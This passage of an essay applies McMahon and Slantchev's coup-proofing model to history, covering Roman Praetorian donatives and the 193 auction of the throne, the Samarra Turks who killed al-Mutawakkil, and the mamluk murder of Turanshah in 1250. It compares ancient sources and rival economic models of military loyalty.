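In McMahon and Slantchev's model the general cannot leave, but that option is easy to add. Suppose a general of strength 3, with b = 0.4 and c = 0.1, faces an outside enemy of strength 2, which he has a 60 per cent chance of defeating. Serving is then worth 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to him, and a coup is worth 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.35. If another prince offers him a post worth 0.5, he leaves instead.

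Now suppose that the ruler has cut all the guard's outside ties and nobody else will take him. The guard attempts a coup, because a coup is still worth more to him (0.35) than serving (0.24). Closing the exit keeps a guard in service only if he already prefers serving to a coup. If he prefers a coup, the exit was protecting the ruler, and without it the guard rebels instead of leaving.

The Samanids kept their throne when Alp Tegin left, but the mamluks who killed Turanshah in 1250 took his throne. These two cases, chosen from centuries of history, can illustrate the mechanism but can't show how often it operated.

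Engineered dependence can still be useful. A guard whose service is worth 0.5 to him, whose coup would be worth 0.3 and whose best offer elsewhere is worth 0.6 will leave if he can. Cutting off that offer keeps him loyal without more pay. Dependence solved this problem for rulers who worried that tribal chiefs would take their men home. It worked best when guards were too weak to take over or were treated well enough not to want to.

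### What a ruler does when both sides know the threat

McMahon and Slantchev first assume that the ruler and the general both know the size of the outside threat. The ruler can then work out how strong the general may become before he rebels and keep him just below that point, so no coup ever happens in this version. The ruler always hires the most competent general available, and picks him from the group that benefits most from the existing order. If even such a general would rebel when fully equipped, the ruler gives him fewer resources than the outside threat calls for, and the state may lose to its enemies as a result.

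Preferring the most competent general need not be reckless, because a ruler who pays nothing extra for competence can offset it by giving the general fewer resources, and so get the same strength for less money. McMahon and Slantchev use this argument against the common view that dictators have to choose between loyal officers and able ones. Buyers for the Mamluk sultans seem to have taken a similar view, since they bid high for the best boys.

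To test this, McMahon and Slantchev traced the 27 commanders who led Iraq's forces under Saddam Hussein in 1987 and 1988, the last years of the war with Iran. If Hussein had tolerated able generals only while he needed them, he should have removed them once the war ended. Instead, eleven kept their posts and eight were promoted. Two died, two retired, and the sources don't show what happened to the other four. Even if Hussein purged all four, he kept 19 of the 25 who survived. McMahon and Slantchev call the test suggestive, but it covers only one regime and a short period. Hussein also invaded Kuwait in 1990, so he still needed able commanders after the war with Iran.

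*Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach's preview of unfinished work with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, reaches a different answer by modelling the relationship as a repeated one. A right-hand man who stages a successful coup becomes the next ruler and may need a right-hand man of his own. Rulers generally pick someone who is neither too incompetent nor too competent, because a more able man costs more to keep in line. Very incompetent rulers hire nobody, and very able ones can afford able deputies. The two models differ mainly in how the ruler controls his man. McMahon and Slantchev's ruler can give a clever general fewer troops. That was harder with a guard whose barracks were in the citadel, so Gehlbach's model may be nearer to the sultan's position, although he has published only an outline of it.

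### When the guard knows more than the ruler

McMahon and Slantchev argue that rulers can't always keep their generals just weak enough to prevent coups, because a general often knows more about the outside threat than the ruler does. Soldiers watch the frontier, question prisoners and judge how dangerous an enemy is, and the ruler depends on what they report.

The general in the earlier example has b = 0.4 and c = 0.1, and at strength 3 he stays loyal only if the threat is at least 7.5. Suppose the ruler thinks the enemy has strength 10 and so equips the general up to strength 3. If the ruler is right, the general stays loyal. If the enemy really has strength 2 and only the general knows it, he has a strong army and little to fear from outside, so he rebels and has a three-in-four chance of success.

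The ruler could prevent a coup in either case by keeping the general's strength at about 1.6, the highest safe level if the enemy has strength 2. But if the enemy turns out to have strength 10, the general would have only a 14 per cent chance of defeating it, compared with 23 per cent for a general of strength 3.

The ruler's choice depends on how likely a small threat seems. If the probability is high enough, the ruler equips the general lightly, which leaves the state exposed to a large enemy. Otherwise, the ruler equips the general more fully but still holds back a little in case the threat is small. If it is small, the general rebels. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the danger comes from disagreement about the threat. A large threat that everyone can see makes the guard less dangerous to the ruler.

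As their main evidence, McMahon and Slantchev cite Piplani and Talmadge, who found fewer coups while a country is at war, and Arbatli and Arbatli, who found fewer even in international crises. In a war, both the ruler and the army can see that the threat is serious. But the pattern fits other explanations equally well. Officers at the front have fewer opportunities to plot, as Piplani and Talmadge argue, and a crisis can rally people around the government. Nobody has directly measured how far a ruler and his officers disagree about a threat, and McMahon and Slantchev suggest using the length of peace as a stand-in.

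The secrets that matter in a palace guard are often about the ruler's enemies at home. The officers outside his door hear about conspiracies, and may even be part of one. A ruler who has cut the guard's ties to everyone else also has fewer people who might tell him what the guard is planning. McMahon and Slantchev do not discuss this, but it makes their conclusion more worrying for the rulers who isolated their guards most.

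### Promises the ruler cannot be trusted to keep

McMahon and Slantchev treat b as fixed. It comes from the social order, as white South Africans' privileges did under apartheid, and the ruler neither pays for it nor can take it away. A mamluk's rations, pay and iqta, by contrast, came from the sultan, who could stop them. Other economists have built their explanation of military disloyalty around this kind of power to withdraw rewards.

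Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, study governments that know a strong army may turn on them. As McMahon and Slantchev describe the argument, a ruler sometimes cannot commit to paying soldiers enough to keep them loyal, because other groups want the money. The ruler then keeps the army smaller than the country needs.

Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, model rich elites who build an army to prevent democracy. The elites can pay the soldiers an efficiency wage, which here means enough to make a coup not worthwhile. They can also pay less and risk a coup, or give up repression and allow democracy. A new democratic government inherits an army it doesn't want. It can't credibly promise the soldiers good pay later, because they know it will shrink the army as soon as it can. Only money paid now can deter a coup, and that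 may be too little to outweigh what the soldiers could gain by seizing power.

An outside enemy helps here too, for a different reason from the one McMahon and Slantchev give. A democracy with a dangerous neighbour needs its army, so soldiers can believe the government will keep paying them.

McMahon and Slantchev object to both accounts. They doubt that dictators would have trouble finding money for soldiers, and they point out that Besley and Robinson's model cannot explain why coups occur, because no coup happens in it. The second complaint is a little unfair, since their own model has no coups either until they add a general with private information. They argue against Acemoglu and colleagues that a government cannot disband an army overnight. The army can stage a coup as long as it exists, so the government has good reason to keep paying it.

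This objection holds as long as the army keeps its strength. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, soldiers worry that the government will get a chance to reform the army, after which they could no longer threaten it. A guard has more cause to worry than an army, because a ruler can replace its officers one at a time, as Turanshah planned to do, without disbanding several thousand men at once. Each officer has to consider whether he will be replaced before the others are ready to act.

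Engineered dependence makes the problem worse, because a guard who has nothing except his master's favour loses everything when the favour ends. In the earlier example, with the cost of a coup at 0.1, a benefit of 0.65 was just enough to keep a general of strength 3 loyal without any outside threat. If he comes to believe there is a one-in-three chance that the ruler will dismiss him and leave him with nothing, he needs an outside threat of 6.5 to stay loyal. If he had a farm or a family business worth 0.5 to him after dismissal, he would need a threat of only about 0.6, because he could more safely wait to see whether the ruler kept his word.

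This calculation adds a chance of dismissal to McMahon and Slantchev's model and assumes that a failed rebel still ends up dead or in prison. A different chance of dismissal would change the numbers, but outside ties would still give a guard a reason to put up with a bad master. Rulers who cut those ties made their guards' loyalty depend on a promise that only the ruler or his heir could keep.

*How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* (2009) argues that commanders of a professional army can credibly promise to support a dictator who shares power with the officers, and credibly threaten one who doesn't, so the dictator's best choice is to accept institutions that make him consult them. This solution requires giving officers a secure say in government, which rulers bought slave soldiers largely to avoid.

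### Betrayal by not fighting

A guard can also betray its ruler by letting someone else overthrow him. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies. A competent army often survives a change of regime because the new rulers need soldiers too, so it has little reason to risk itself for the old ruler in a popular uprising or rebellion. The forces that abandoned the caliph al-Amin when his war went badly betrayed him in this way.

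McMahon and Slantchev's claim that outside threats keep generals loyal assumes that a general gets nothing if the outsiders win, as Paine's *The Dictator's Powersharing Dilemma* (2019) points out. Such a general has to fight. But a general who expects the outsiders to treat him well may abandon the ruler when the outside threat is strong. Paine therefore expects a competent army to be loyal mainly against radical movements that would destroy the whole elite, including the soldiers.

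Engineered dependence may discourage this kind of betrayal, but it can also give a guard a reason to seize power himself. A guard whose position depends entirely on one master can expect little from whoever replaces him, so he has every reason to fight, as the freedmen in al-Tabari's story did when they hamstrung their horses. But he may also prefer a coup to letting outsiders take over. Paine's *Supporting Information for "Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma"* shows mathematically that a competent army prefers a coup to standing aside if it would do badly enough under the outsiders. If it would do well enough under them, it prefers standing aside, however strong they are. In between, it prefers a coup if the outsiders are weak and standing aside if they are strong.

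When a ruler ties his guards' fate to his own, any betrayal becomes more likely to take the form of a coup, though betrayal itself does not necessarily become more common. In Paine's model, worsening an army's prospects under new rulers makes it more willing to defend the present one, and somewhat less likely to stage a coup if a coup was already its preferred form of betrayal. Reducing those prospects to zero can rule out desertion to the enemy, but the chance of a coup stays above zero, because the army still rebels if it values the present ruler less than its chance of a successful coup.

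### One general and one decision

McMahon and Slantchev built their model to examine the dilemma in its simplest form, and say it is not a general model of coups. Four of its simplifications matter most for the guards in Rome, Baghdad, Cairo and Istanbul.

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the general decides alone, but a guard has to act as a group. Plotters need to win over or neutralise the rest, and anyone they approach may betray them. McMahon and Slantchev mention that very large and complex armies may be harder to turn against a ruler for this reason, but set the point aside because few countries can afford such armies. The Mamluk barracks made plotting easier. Boys who grew up there together, with no friends outside, shared a bond called khushdashiyya, so a plotter knew whom he could trust. The sultans isolated the boys to make them loyal to their master, but the isolation also let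 them act together without him.

The general also decides only once, and the game ends when the outside threat has passed. Real rulers have to live with a strong guard after the enemy has left. McMahon and Slantchev recognise this danger, and suggest that some rulers may prefer a lasting rivalry to a peace in which their soldiers have nobody else to fight. The mamluks killed Turanshah shortly after they had helped defeat a French crusade in Egypt, which fits this pattern. He had also threatened their jobs, so the end of the war cannot be the whole explanation.

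McMahon and Slantchev also treat loyalty only as a result of incentives, not as a trait, while the sultans spent years trying to raise boys who would love them as fathers. In the model, a general who felt such love would find service more rewarding (a higher b) or rebellion more painful (a higher c). That can keep a strong guard loyal while the feeling lasts, but the feeling is for a particular man and may not pass to his successor when he dies.

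Finally, the general in the model can only obey or rebel. A ruler can try to keep the gains from rebellion low by raising a second armed force as a counterweight, but a guard who might still win can gain without fighting. He can let the ruler see that a coup is possible and ask for more in return for not attempting it. The stronger he is, the more he can demand. If fighting would take 0.1 off his expected gain and there is no outside threat, a general of strength 3 has no reason to settle for less than 0.65, and one of strength 6 can hold out for about 0.76.

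## How the Praetorians turned protection into a price

A guard strong enough to overthrow its ruler can demand money for not doing so. In Rome, emperors paid this money as donatives, which were cash gifts to their soldiers. They paid the largest donatives when they came to power, because they needed the Praetorians most then. A new emperor had no record of paying anyone, most of the provinces had yet to swear loyalty to him, and another candidate might be nearby. The guard could escort him to the palace and frighten the senate into confirming him, or do the same for his rival.

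Anyone who wanted the throne therefore went to the guard's camp early. Tacitus writes in *The Histories* that when the emperor Galba adopted an heir in AD 69, his court considered announcing it in the Forum, the senate or the camp, and chose the camp. Pertinax, who became emperor through a palace plot in 193, went secretly to the camp at night before going to the senate, where he announced that the soldiers had named him emperor.

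### One camp on the edge of the city

Augustus had kept the cohorts apart, which made it hard for them to act together. In about AD 20 or 23, Sejanus moved them all into a single walled camp on the outskirts of Rome. He said that scattered soldiers became unruly, that troops in one place could respond better to an emergency, and that the men would behave better away from the city's temptations. Tacitus treats these reasons as pretexts. In his account, Sejanus wanted every cohort to receive orders at the same moment, and he wanted the men to see how many they were, which would make them confident and everyone else afraid.

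The pretexts may also have been true, since troops who can reach a riot quickly can reach the palace quickly too. In terms of McMahon and Slantchev's model, the move made the guard stronger against the emperor without adding soldiers.

Sejanus gained little from it. When Tiberius turned on him in 31, the guardsmen did not defend their commander, and the emperor gave them cash for not intervening. The camp outlasted Sejanus, as did the idea that the guard could expect a reward for not taking the wrong side.

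### AD 41: 15,000 sesterces

In January 41 a group led by Cassius Chaerea, an officer of the guard, killed the emperor Caligula. Other guardsmen took Caligula's uncle Claudius to their camp. The consuls and the senate opposed the guard for a day. They occupied the Forum and the Capitol with the city cohorts and talked of restoring the Republic. When they summoned Claudius, he replied that he was being held by force.

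According to Suetonius's *The Life of Claudius*, by the next day the senators were quarrelling, and the crowd outside was calling for a single ruler and naming Claudius. He let the armed soldiers swear allegiance to him and promised each of them 15,000 sesterces. Suetonius calls him the first of the Caesars to buy the loyalty of the troops.

Tacitus's mutineer put the guard's pay in AD 14 at two denarii a day, or 2,920 sesterces a year. At that rate, the sum Claudius promised at his accession was worth just over five years' pay, and almost a third of the roughly 46,700 sesterces a guardsman earned in wages over the full sixteen years of service. Augustus's legacy of 1,000 sesterces had been worth about four months' pay.

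Suetonius calls the payment bribery, which may be too simple. The guardsmen had taken Claudius to the camp before he promised them anything. Ross Cowan says in *grim guardians* that they acted to secure their continued employment, since a restored Republic would have had no emperor to guard. They depended on the office, so any member of the ruling family would do. The gift may have rewarded a choice they had already made, but later soldiers could see only that the guardsmen had received five years' wages for choosing an emperor.

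Claudius kept up his relationship with the guard. He issued coins that praised its loyalty, and on each anniversary of his accession he went to the camp, handed out a smaller gift and put on gladiator fights for the men. He had a separate bodyguard of Germans, but in a crisis he went to the Praetorians.

### AD 68–69: 30,000 sesterces that nobody paid

The praetorian prefect Nymphidius Sabinus made the next large promise in 68, as revolts spread in the west. He told his soldiers that Nero had already fled to Egypt, though Nero was still in Rome, and persuaded them to proclaim Galba, the elderly governor of a Spanish province. He promised them a reward in Galba's name and did not intend to pay it himself. Plutarch, in *Life of Galba*, gives the sum as 7,500 drachmas for each guardsman and 1,250 for each soldier serving outside Rome. A drachma was worth a denarius, or four sesterces, so each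 guardsman expected 30,000 sesterces, or ten years' pay. Each of the other soldiers was promised 5,000 sesterces, about five and a half years of a legionary's pay.

Only Plutarch gives figures for the promised gifts. Suetonius, in *The Life of Galba*, says that officers promised a larger gift than usual, and Tacitus mentions promised gifts. All three report Galba's answer that he chose his soldiers and did not buy them.

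Galba may not have been able to pay. If the guard still had its AD 23 strength of between 4,500 and 9,000 men, its share of the promised money alone came to between 135 and 270 million sesterces. Tacitus puts Nero's gifts to his favourites at 22 million gold pieces, or 2,200 million sesterces. Galba tried to take back nine-tenths of the money, but the recipients had spent nearly all of it. Plutarch thought nobody could raise the promised sum without doing far more harm than Nero had.

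But the soldiers would have settled for much less. According to Plutarch, they hoped for at least what Nero had given them, and Tacitus thought the slightest generosity would have won them over. Galba gave nothing, even when he presented his adopted heir, Piso, at the camp. He also made the men fear for their jobs by dismissing two of their senior officers, and Suetonius adds that he discharged many guardsmen on suspicion of having supported Nymphidius.

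Otho, a former governor whom Galba had passed over in favour of Piso, spent very little in comparison. Whenever Galba dined at his house, Otho gave each man of the cohort on duty a gold piece, worth about twelve days' pay. When a guardsman quarrelled with a neighbour over a boundary, Otho bought the neighbour's farm and gave it to the guardsman. On 15 January 69, twenty-three soldiers hailed Otho as emperor and carried him towards the camp, and about as many joined on the way. The officer in charge of the camp feared for his life and let them in. Tacitus writes that a few dared the crime, more wanted it and everybody accepted it.

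Meanwhile Galba's heir, Piso, stood on the palace steps and promised the soldiers on duty as large a gift for staying loyal as others would get for treason. Galba had refused for months to buy soldiers, but Piso made this offer within hours of the revolt. Otho's soldiers killed both men that day.

Rome was unusually full of other troops that winter, including a legion from Spain and detachments from Germany, Britain and the Danube provinces. They did not save Galba. Tacitus says they favoured nobody in particular but were available to anyone bold enough to use them. The soldiers Nero had raised from the fleet joined the Praetorians at once, because Galba had massacred their comrades on his way into the city.

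### AD 193: from 12,000 to 25,000 sesterces

On the last night of 192, the praetorian prefect Laetus, together with the emperor's chamberlain and mistress, murdered Commodus. They did not trust the guard with the news. Herodian's *History of the Roman Empire* describes two slaves carrying the body out as a bundle of laundry, past sentries who were drunk or dozing on their spears. Laetus then told his men that Commodus had died of apoplexy and presented Pertinax, a respected general, as the new emperor.

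The sources differ on why the soldiers accepted Pertinax. Cassius Dio writes in *Roman History* that Pertinax promised them 12,000 sesterces each. Herodian mentions no money and says that a cheering crowd surrounded the guardsmen, who were few and unarmed because of the New Year festival, and left them little choice. Both accounts could be true, but Dio is the better witness to the payment because he was a senator who heard Pertinax speak that night and followed the finances closely.

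Dio reports that Pertinax found one million sesterces in the treasury, enough to pay 83 guardsmen what he had promised them. He raised the rest by auctioning Commodus's statues, horses, furniture and favourites. He paid the guard in full, but they killed him 87 days after his accession.

Pertinax angered the Praetorians more by restraining them than by leaving money unpaid. He stopped them from looting and, Herodian adds, from carrying axes and hitting people in the street. He ended his first speech at the camp by promising to put right what was wrong, and the men suspected that he meant the privileges Commodus had given them. Then he claimed in the senate that he had given the soldiers as much as Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus had in 161. Soldiers who were present knew this was false, because those emperors had given about 20,000 sesterces a man. Those emperors had also inherited 2,700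 million sesterces.

In Dio's account, Laetus felt that Pertinax had not rewarded him enough, so he executed a number of soldiers and pretended that the emperor had ordered it. Two hundred of the other soldiers then forced their way into the palace. Pertinax went out to talk to them, and most had already put away their swords when one man attacked him.

Before he was killed, Pertinax had sent his father-in-law Sulpicianus, the prefect of the city, to calm the camp. Sulpicianus stayed there to bid for the throne. A rich senator, Didius Julianus, arrived outside the gates and began to make his own offers, and soldiers carried the bids between them. When Sulpicianus reached 20,000 sesterces a man, Julianus raised it by 5,000 in a single bid, shouting the sum and showing it on his fingers. He also warned the soldiers that Sulpicianus might avenge Pertinax, and they let Julianus in.

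Herodian instead has the guardsmen wait a day or two before their loudest men announced from the wall that the empire was for sale. Julianus heard about it over dinner, and his wife, daughter and hangers-on talked him into going. The soldiers refused to deal with Sulpicianus, and Herodian gives no sum. In the life of Julianus in the *Historia Augusta*, a late Roman collection of imperial biographies, two officers found him outside the locked senate house and took him to the camp, although he told them that someone else was already emperor. Livius' *Didius Julianus*, a modern account, dates the sale to 28 March, the day of the murder, which rules out Herodian's delay.

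Dio, who was in Rome at the time, says the soldiers killed an emperor without having a successor ready, found two senators who wanted to be emperor, and let them bid against each other. He compares this to an auction. The nineteenth-century historian Barthold Niebuhr refused to believe that the senators had bid this way, but all three ancient accounts have Julianus outside the wall, offering the soldiers money for the throne. Only Herodian says that the guard advertised the throne.

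Several ancient writers also state or hint that Julianus took part in a plot against Pertinax. *Another Look at the Assassination of Pertinax and the Accession of Julianus* (Appelbaum, 2007) explores this possibility. If he did, the guard may have been collecting payment under an earlier agreement. However, Dio doesn't mention his involvement, which counts against this, since Dio loathed Julianus and had no reason to spare him.

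### How one payment shaped the next

The table gives each sum in years of a guardsman's pay. The emperor Domitian raised soldiers' wages by about a third in the 80s, and the later rows use a figure of about 3,900 sesterces a year, on the assumption that the guard's pay rose in proportion. Generalist Academy's *Emperor auction* (2020) puts a guardsman's pay in 193 at about 2,500 sesterces a year, which would make Julianus's bid worth ten years' pay. The 2,500 figure is probably too low, because guardsmen had earned more than that under Augustus.

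| Occasion | Sesterces per man | Years of pay | Source of the sum | Did the soldiers get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41, Claudius | 15,000 | 5.1 | Suetonius | Yes |
| 68, Nymphidius in Galba's name | 30,000 | 10.3 | Plutarch | No |
| 161, Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus | about 20,000 | 5.1 | Cassius Dio | Yes |
| 193, Pertinax | 12,000 | 3.1 | Cassius Dio | Yes |
| 193, Sulpicianus's bid | 20,000 | 5.1 | Cassius Dio | No, they chose Julianus |
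| 193, Julianus's bid | 25,000 | 6.4 | Cassius Dio | Not in full, according to Herodian |

Each payment became the standard for judging the next emperor. Guardsmen served sixteen years, so hardly any of those who muttered at Pertinax in 193 could have received the gift of 161, yet they knew the amount. An emperor who inherited an empty treasury was still expected to match a payment made from a full one.

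The soldiers also had a reason to punish an emperor who refused to pay them. Plutarch says they hated Galba partly because they thought he was setting a rule for later emperors. If he had survived without paying, his successors could have tried the same, so killing him protected the payments soldiers could expect at future accessions.

Even so, the sums emperors actually paid did not rise steadily. Measured in years of pay, the gift of 161 was no larger than that of 41, and Pertinax's was smaller. The highest figures came from Nymphidius, who was promising another man's money, and from Julianus, who had a rival to beat. Donatives also gave soldiers an interest in short reigns, because each emperor paid them for his accession only once, however long he lived, but they seldom acted on it. After Galba's death, guardsmen did not kill another reigning emperor for 124 years.

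### Why the guard did not rule in its own name

Nymphidius was the one prefect in these episodes who tried to take the throne. He had no family claim to it, so he let people say that he was Caligula's son, although Plutarch reports a common belief that his father was a gladiator. A friend warned him that not one district of Rome would call him Caesar. On the night he planned to have himself proclaimed, an officer named Antonius Honoratus asked the soldiers whether they meant to kill a relative of Augustus's wife Livia and replace him with Nymphidia's son. The soldiers shut the camp gates, and when Nymphidius arrived with a memorized speech, they killed him.

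The guard chose men whom others might obey. Claudius belonged to the imperial family. Before Pertinax was murdered, plotters picked the consul Falco to replace him because of his birth and wealth. Julianus was a former consul, and he still went to the senate on his first evening as emperor to have his title confirmed, with armed men around the building and inside the chamber. A common soldier could not have won that vote, and without it he would have struggled to collect the taxes that paid the guard.

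The legions were a greater obstacle. Tacitus wrote that Galba's rise had revealed that an emperor could be made outside Rome. In 193 the governors of Britain, Pannonia on the Danube and Syria each commanded three legions, and any of them could outnumber the Praetorians. If the guard had taken the throne itself, it would have had to fight these governors, like the usurping general in McMahon and Slantchev's model. By selling the throne, the Praetorians left that fight to the buyer.

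Julianus reigned for sixty-six days. Herodian says the guard abandoned him because he had lied about his wealth and could not pay what he had promised. Dio does not mention a default. He describes soldiers who had grown soft in the city, were exhausted by digging defences and were terrified of Septimius Severus, the governor of Pannonia, who was marching on Rome. Severus wrote to them that they would come to no harm if they gave up the killers of Pertinax and kept the peace. Instead of fighting for the man to whom they had sold the throne, they arrested the killers and told the consul, and the senate condemned Julianus to death. Severus later tricked the guard into surrendering and replaced it.

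### How far to trust the story

Almost everything in this account comes from writers who disliked the guard. Tacitus and Dio were senators, and the Praetorians frightened senators. Dio, who had received a praetorship from Pertinax and had often argued against Julianus in court, admits he feared for his life the night Julianus took power. Plutarch, Suetonius and Herodian were not senators as far as anyone knows, but they shared the view that soldiers should obey emperors, not choose them.

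Modern historians have been kinder to the Praetorians. A review of Bingham's *The Praetorian Guard* calls the corps "a greatly maligned institution" and says her book shows that its bad reputation is undeserved. In popular culture, the guards sold their loyalty to the highest bidder, but according to Open Letters Monthly's *Book Review*, Bingham describes men who also helped fight fires and kept order at public games. They helped crush the conspiracies around Claudius's wife Messalina in 48 and the senator Gaius Piso in 65. A plot that fails because the guard stays loyal leaves less of a mark on the historical record than the murder of an emperor.

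Writers also say "the Praetorians" when they mean a few of them. Laetus murdered Commodus and deceived his own men about it. Tacitus says the soldiers deserted Nero because they were tricked and pressured, not by choice. Out of a force of thousands, forty or fifty men brought Otho to the camp and two hundred invaded Pertinax's palace. The rest mostly waited to see who would win. The guard as a whole was therefore less wicked than the old story has it, but emperors were no safer, because two hundred guardsmen could kill one while the others stood by.

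The killings and the payments are not in doubt. De la Bédoyère's *Praetorian* describes a guard that was fiercely loyal to some emperors and ruthless with others, which fits the evidence better than either extreme. But the critics have weakened the idea that pay alone decided which emperors lived. Pertinax paid in full and was killed because he tried to stop the soldiers from robbing and beating civilians. Galba might have lived if he had paid the soldiers a fraction of what they were owed.

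## How loyalty to one master turned against his heir

The Praetorians needed an emperor to guard, and one member of the ruling family suited them almost as well as another. A mamluk, by contrast, owed his loyalty to the particular man who had bought and freed him. He was also bound to the comrades whom the same master had freed, a tie called khushdashiyya. When the master died, the bond among the comrades remained, and they often held the palace and the best regiment.

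The master's son had not bought or freed these men. He usually had friends and slaves of his own who expected a share of the offices and land revenues, and he could reward them only by taking posts from his father's officers. Those officers had spent years together, had few relatives to support them and could see that they would all lose their posts at the same time.

An heir could buy and train his own regiment, but boys bought at twelve took years to become soldiers, and meanwhile his father's soldiers guarded him. He could become patron only to the boys still in training, not to the officers his father had already freed. Barquq, for example, bought the future sultan Inal but died in 1399 before freeing him, so Barquq's son Faraj freed Inal and became his patron.

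### Samarra, 836–870

Al-Mutasim's Turks rode down people in the crowded streets of Baghdad, and the townspeople killed some of them in return. In 836 the caliph moved his court and army to a new capital at Samarra, about 125 kilometres up the Tigris. According to the geographer al-Yaqubi, who wrote some fifty years later, al-Mutasim settled the Turks there in quarters away from the rest of the population, bought slave women for them to marry, and put the women on the payroll. He forbade the men to divorce these wives or to marry into local families.

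Al-Mutasim wanted his Turkish soldiers' children to marry one another, whereas the later sultans of Egypt tried in principle to keep soldiers' sons out of the elite. By the 860s some sons of al-Mutasim's commanders were commanding troops themselves. The soldiers' families also lived on the caliph's money, so a threat to a soldier's pay was a threat to his wife and children.

Al-Mutasim died in 842, and his son al-Wathiq kept the leading Turkish commanders. Al-Wathiq died in 847 without naming an heir. Two of those commanders, Itakh and Wasif, joined the chief ministers and the chief judge to choose the next caliph. They passed over al-Wathiq's young son and picked his brother al-Mutawakkil.

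Al-Mutawakkil then tried to free himself from the men who had chosen him. Officials acting on his orders seized Itakh on the way back from the pilgrimage to Mecca, and Itakh died in prison in 849. The caliph recruited troops who were not Turks and gave influence to his close friend al-Fath ibn Khaqan. In 858 he moved the court to Damascus but came back within months. He also humiliated his eldest son, al-Muntasir, and seemed ready to put a younger son ahead of him in the succession.

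In 861 al-Mutawakkil ordered officials to confiscate Wasif's estates and hand them to al-Fath. That December, according to al-Tabari, a group of Turkish guardsmen broke in on the caliph while he was drinking with his companions and killed him and al-Fath. Al-Muntasir became caliph, and many believed he had known of the plot.

Al-Mutasim's Turks killed his son al-Mutawakkil nineteen years after al-Mutasim himself died. Before that, they had served another of his sons peacefully and al-Mutawakkil for fourteen years. Al-Mutawakkil spent most of those fourteen years trying to weaken them, and they killed him when he began to take the property of a senior commander. Al-Mutasim's death removed one reason for their loyalty, but it did not by itself make them rebel.

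For the next nine years the soldiers at Samarra decided who ruled, though they always chose from the Abbasid family. Al-Muntasir died after six months. The commanders then chose his cousin al-Mustain because they feared that another son of al-Mutawakkil would avenge his father. When al-Mustain fled to Baghdad in 865, the troops who had stayed in Samarra freed al-Mutazz, a son of al-Mutawakkil, from confinement and made him caliph. They besieged Baghdad until al-Mustain abdicated, and al-Mutazz later had him killed.

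The soldiers needed pay more than they feared revenge. Al-Tabari reports an estimate that a year's pay for the troops equaled two years of the empire's land tax. The figure may be inflated, but al-Mutazz certainly could not pay. In 869 his soldiers lowered their demand to 50,000 dinars. He asked his mother for the money, but she said she had none. The soldiers deposed him, he died in their custody, and one of their commanders then found about a million dinars that she had hidden. His successor, al-Muhtadi, tried to set the commanders against each other, and they killed him in 870.

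The next caliph, al-Mutamid, reigned for twenty-two years. His brother al-Muwaffaq got on well with the Turkish commanders, took charge of the army and used it to fight a great rebellion of enslaved labourers in southern Iraq. The soldiers now had regular work under a member of the ruling family whom they trusted, and no more caliphs were murdered at Samarra.

### The hidden death of al-Salih Ayyub

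In Cairo, al-Salih Ayyub quartered his best-known regiment on the island of Roda in the Nile. Its men took the name Bahriyya from *bahr*, an Arabic word for the sea or a great river. They belonged to a larger body of his mamluks, the Salihiyya, named after him. Even these men did not always obey him. He imprisoned or exiled a number of them, and when he wanted his captive brother killed, most refused and he found only four who would do it.

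Al-Salih had sent his son Turanshah to govern Hisn Kayfa, a fortress town on the upper Tigris, far from Egypt. *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate* (El-Merheb, 2024) collects the evidence of how little al-Salih trusted his son. Al-Salih told Husam al-Din, his deputy in Cairo, that no good would come of Turanshah. He wanted Husam al-Din to keep the throne vacant after his death and ask the caliph in Baghdad to name a sultan. When Husam al-Din suggested bringing Turanshah to Cairo, al-Salih shouted that he would bring him there only to kill him.

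Most of this goes back to Husam al-Din, the friend and chief informant of the chronicler Ibn Wasil. Husam al-Din later served the regime of Turanshah's murderers, so he had a reason to say that al-Salih had rejected his son. El-Merheb points out that the two friends' changing opinion of Turanshah coloured much of what survives about him. In another tradition, al-Salih left his son written advice to honour the Bahriyya and rely on them, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep him off the throne.

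In June 1249 a crusading army under Louis IX of France landed in Egypt and took the port of Damietta. Al-Salih, who was very ill, died at Mansura on 22 November. His widow Shajar al-Durr, the army commander Fakhr al-Din and the chief eunuch kept his death secret. Servants kept carrying meals to his tent, and one who could imitate his handwriting forged his orders. The officers swore loyalty to the sultan, whom they believed to be alive, and to Turanshah as his heir. The body was secretly taken by boat to Roda.

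Aqtay, a leader of the Bahriyya, travelled to Hisn Kayfa to fetch Turanshah, who set out in December with about fifty companions. In February 1250, before he arrived, Louis's brother Robert of Artois surprised the Egyptian camp, killed Fakhr al-Din and charged into Mansura. The Bahriyya and the townspeople trapped his knights in the streets and killed most of them, including Robert. Turanshah joined the army later that month. In early April the crusaders retreated towards Damietta, sick and short of food, and the Egyptians captured Louis and most of his army.

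In about three months after its master's death, the regiment won the decisive battle of the war, and one of its leaders fetched the heir, Turanshah, from another country. Its officers then asked Turanshah to confirm their posts and iqtas.

### The murder of Turanshah

Turanshah gave the offices closest to him to men from Hisn Kayfa. He made one of his African eunuchs master of the household and another master of the guard. He also demanded that Shajar al-Durr hand over his father's treasure, and she complained to the mamluks. Later historians added that when drunk he sliced the tops off candles and shouted that he would do the same to the Bahriyya. They wrote under the rule of men who had gained from his death, so that story is weaker evidence than the appointments.

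The knight Jean de Joinville, a prisoner on a galley moored beside Sultan Turanshah's camp at Fariskur, described the plot in a memoir that Fordham University publishes in English translation. In his account, the emirs whom Turanshah had dismissed from his council met, and an old emir told them that the sultan had taken away the rank his father had given them. He warned that once Turanshah was safely inside Damietta, he would throw them into prison to die, as his grandfather had done to emirs who had captured two French counts. He said it would be better to kill Turanshah first.

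The emirs persuaded men of the guard to attack Sultan Turanshah at the end of a feast. His sword-bearer struck first and split the sultan's hand open. Turanshah went back to the emirs for help, not knowing that they were behind the attack. The guardsmen replied that since he accused them of wanting to kill him, they had better do it before he killed them. The plotters then told the rest of the army that Damietta had fallen and that the sultan was on his way there, so the troops galloped off. Five hundred horsemen stayed to hunt Turanshah down.

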